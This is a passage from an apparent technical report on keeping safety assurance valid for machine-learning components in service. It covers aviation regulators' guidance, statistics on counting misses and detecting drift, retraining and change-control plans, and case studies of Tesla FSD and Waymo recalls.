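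Industrial safety engineers use IEC 61508, which grades safety functions by how often they may fail. A function that acts on demand may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands at safety integrity level 2, and between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 at level 3. The detector's limit of one miss in a thousand encounters would lie on the boundary between these levels. A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), sorts AI into three classes by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, with additional measures, or not at all. The altitude adviser is close to the first class, while the detector probably belongs in the second.

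British nuclear regulation depends heavily on safety cases, which plant operators must write and maintain. For software in safety systems, regulators expect evidence of good development practice and, separately, an independent examination of the finished product. Requiring both would meet the FAA's objection to relying on process evidence, although reviewers of a neural network would have to rely on tests.

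## Keeping the evidence valid in service

An approval applies to one trained model on one type of computer, used under stated conditions. Any of these can change in service, and the evidence in the assurance case may then no longer describe the system in the aircraft. The numbers for the detector and the surrogate are again invented.

### Learned and learning systems

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that, under EASA's guidance, the hardware and software that run the model must match those validated during certification. Moving the model to a new processor requires an impact analysis, even if the weights stay the same. EASA also expects version control for the collected data, the datasets and the tools that transformed the data. Zheng and colleagues would extend version control to the specifications of the model's inputs and outputs.

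According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the designer of a "learned" model, which stays fixed in service, can assure it once and then monitor it under the programme that covers the rest of the aircraft. The designer may train the model further on recorded flights, but each new version needs its own assurance.

If the detector were a "learning" model that adjusted its weights after every flight, 200 aircraft would soon carry 200 different networks, none of them the one the team tested. Nobody can qualify every version, so the FAA concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The agency treats this as a research topic that may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification. Halldale reports that EASA's proposed rules would keep learning models out of safety-related systems.

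### What to record

EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data: operators check how crews use the system, developers look for drift and unexpected behaviour, and investigators reconstruct accidents. The recording should start no later than the system does and include, where possible, the inputs that preceded a deviation.

The detector cannot store every image. One 12-megapixel greyscale image per second takes up about 43 gigabytes an hour before compression. The team could save the images around each alert or disagreement, plus a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the archive would contain only events that had already been flagged.

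| Signal | What it can reveal | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics, such as haze and sun position | Flights in a different mix of conditions from the one assumed | Available at once, but doesn't show whether the output was right |
| Disagreement with the radio receiver | Missed aircraft that transmit | Covers only half of encounters |
| Monitor activations | Images unlike the training data, or failing equipment | No alarms could mean no faults or a faulty monitor |
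| Alerts that the pilot dismisses | False alerts | The pilot may dismiss a correct alert, and a miss produces no alert to dismiss |
| Confirmed errors | Real misses | May arrive months late, and only if somebody noticed |

An engineer can check the bracket surrogate whenever necessary by running a full simulation, which takes six hours. Logging the surrogate's error on the winning design of each search would show whether new designs are moving away from the training data. The engineer should also repeat the checks when the simulation software changes, because the 500 training examples came from the old version.

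### Counting misses in the field

Suppose 200 aircraft each fly 500 hours a year. At one encounter per 100 hours, the fleet meets 1,000 intruders a year. With the claimed miss rate of 10⁻³, the expected number of misses is one, and the probability of exactly k misses is approximately

e⁻¹ / k!

Two or more misses therefore occur by chance in 26% of years, and five or more in 0.4%. A threshold also has to detect a detector that has become worse:

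| Misses in 1,000 encounters | Rate as claimed | Twice the claimed rate | Five times the claimed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 26% | 59% | 96% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 5% | 56% |

Five misses in a year are almost certainly not a coincidence, but if the miss rate doubled, an alarm set at five would not go off in 19 years out of 20.

These figures assume that the team learns of every miss. If pilots notice and report only 40% of them, a detector five times worse than claimed produces two reports a year on average, and the chance of five or more reports is 5% instead of 56%. Lowering the threshold to three reports raises the chance of catching the problem to 32%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. But the team can choose this threshold only if it has a good estimate of the share of misses that pilots report.

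### Thresholds and repeated looks

To prepare for in-service monitoring, EASA expects applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. Without thresholds set in advance, a team that sees three misses can easily convince itself that three is normal. The plan should also state what happens when the count reaches each threshold, such as an investigation at three misses and a restriction on use at five.

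Each check of the data adds another chance of a false alarm. If the team checks once a year for ten years, a detector that performs exactly as claimed has a 57% chance of recording at least three misses in one or more of those years, and a 3.6% chance of recording at least five.

With a running score, the team can check the claimed miss rate after every encounter. The score starts at 1 and compares the claimed rate of 0.001 with a rate five times higher, 0.005. Each miss multiplies the score by 0.005/0.001 = 5, and each encounter without a miss multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. An alarm is raised if the score reaches 100. If encounters are independent and the claim is true, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1%. Three misses in the first 50 encounters would raise an alarm, but by the 1,000th encounter it would take six misses in total.

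After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the score is only 0.018, so it would rise slowly if the detector then got worse. The team can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. They would then notice deterioration sooner, but would eventually get a false alarm even if the detector stayed good.

### Drift in the inputs

Changes in the inputs often show up long before enough misses accumulate to reveal a problem. Suppose the share of encounters with low sun over snow rises from 1% to 3%, which doubles the detector's average miss rate. In 1,000 encounters, the team would see about 30 in this condition instead of 10, far more than chance would explain if encounters are independent. But the team would have only a 5% chance of seeing five or more misses.

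The team should estimate the share from flight records, sun position and snow cover. Counting only the encounters that the detector reported would undercount the conditions in which it misses the most.

In very large samples, even harmless changes are statistically significant. If average brightness changes by one-hundredth of the standard deviation across images, the difference between two sets of a million independent images is about seven standard errors. Drift thresholds should therefore depend on how much a change affects the miss rate. Monitoring input statistics can also fail to detect a concept shift, as with the worn pump bearing.

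### Driving automation in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) controls a car while the driver watches the road. Its software should detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view, and warn the driver. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating this function in October 2024 after identifying four crashes in reduced visibility.

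The investigation concerns a failure to recognise the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). According to Electrek, this step typically precedes a recall.

A log of monitor activations would not reveal this kind of fault, because the log would be empty whether the monitor missed glare or the day was clear. The crashes became known through mandatory crash reports and the media. Even those records may be incomplete, since Electrek reports that NHTSA believes Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes. Nine crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but calculating a failure rate also requires the distance driven in poor visibility.

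Tesla has updated the software since the first crashes. NHTSA is concerned about the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2026). It has asked Tesla why it developed the updates, how they affect detection and warnings, and how they relate to the nine crashes.

### Retraining as a change

Retraining can introduce failures in cases that the old model handled correctly. Suppose the old network misses 20 of 20,000 archived encounters and the new one misses 12. The new network has corrected 15 of the old misses but added seven new ones. If all seven involve gliders over forest, the new detector is worse for pilots who fly there. The overall improvement is also uncertain. If the two networks were equally good, the 22 encounters on which they differ would favour the new one at least this strongly about 7% of the time.

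The misses that prompted the retraining usually go into the new training set, so the team needs fresh test data.

For other changes, EASA lists which objectives apply again. For the detector, the list would mean roughly this:

| Change | Main evidence to repeat | Evidence that can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a new region | Data, model tests and checks of the installed network | Choice of model and training tools |
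| Detecting drones as well as aircraft | Nearly everything | Very little |
| New version of the training software | Training, model tests and checks of the installed network | Collected and labelled data |
| New processor | Conversion and tests on the new hardware | Data and tests of the trained model |

In all four cases, the applicant also has to revisit the functions that monitor and record the model's behaviour.

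A staged release limits the harm from a bad update. If 20 aircraft receive the new network and fly 125 hours each, they meet about 25 intruders. Even if the network misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is 11%, so this stage can reveal software crashes or frequent false alerts but not a doubled miss rate. If the processors have enough capacity, the team could learn more by running the new network in the background on all 200 aircraft and examining each disagreement with the old one. This comparison would not reveal intruders that both networks miss.

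Rollback requires an archived copy of the old version that still works with the current hardware. It also brings back whatever fault the update corrected. Another temporary measure is to narrow the operational design domain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect that led Waymo to do this in 2026: on faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. By 20 April, all affected cars had tighter weather limits and updated maps, but the final remedy was still in development, according to NHTSA. Another NHTSA recall notice explains that Waymo also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones and continue at speed.

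### Approving a plan of changes

If the detector's team needs 3,744 fresh encounters without a miss to assure each version and can stage 20 a day, every release requires about 187 days of flying. The FAA acknowledges that the need for assurance limits how often developers can update a model, and wants future methods to include proportionate ways of assuring a revision.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets a medical device manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely risks and benefits. After authorisation, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

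The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn. Changes planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provision doesn't automatically apply to aviation, because it is outside the section of the Act that EASA's proposed rules address.

A plan for the detector might allow retraining with more snow images if the task, network design and operating conditions stay the same. It would have to cap the number of attempts. A network whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the test, so a team that tries ten such networks, each on fresh encounters, has a 40% chance that at least one passes. A plan also works only for changes whose side effects the test can reveal, because a change to one part of a system can cause errors in another.

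### Robotaxis and school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. Waymo's driverless cars already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. This led some cars that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that they were in its way and drive on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

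Waymo's field monitoring identified an event on 22 September that engineers later recognised as the first known case of the fault. They found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo then changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It released the fix in stages from 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA's report lists 12 citations and no collisions.

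Monitoring from outside the company also mattered. In an email to Waymo, Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. According to The Robot Report, the district said five of them happened after Waymo had promised software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were boarding or leaving buses.

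On 12 January 2026, after the recall, another car passed a school bus in Austin while children were boarding. The car had first stopped correctly, and its software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had not yet determined the probable cause. Testing the revised software alone might not have revealed the problem, because the remote assistant was also part of the system.

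On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will also investigate what caused the later incidents.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, schools close for the summer, and the number of citations means little without the number of stopped buses the cars encountered.
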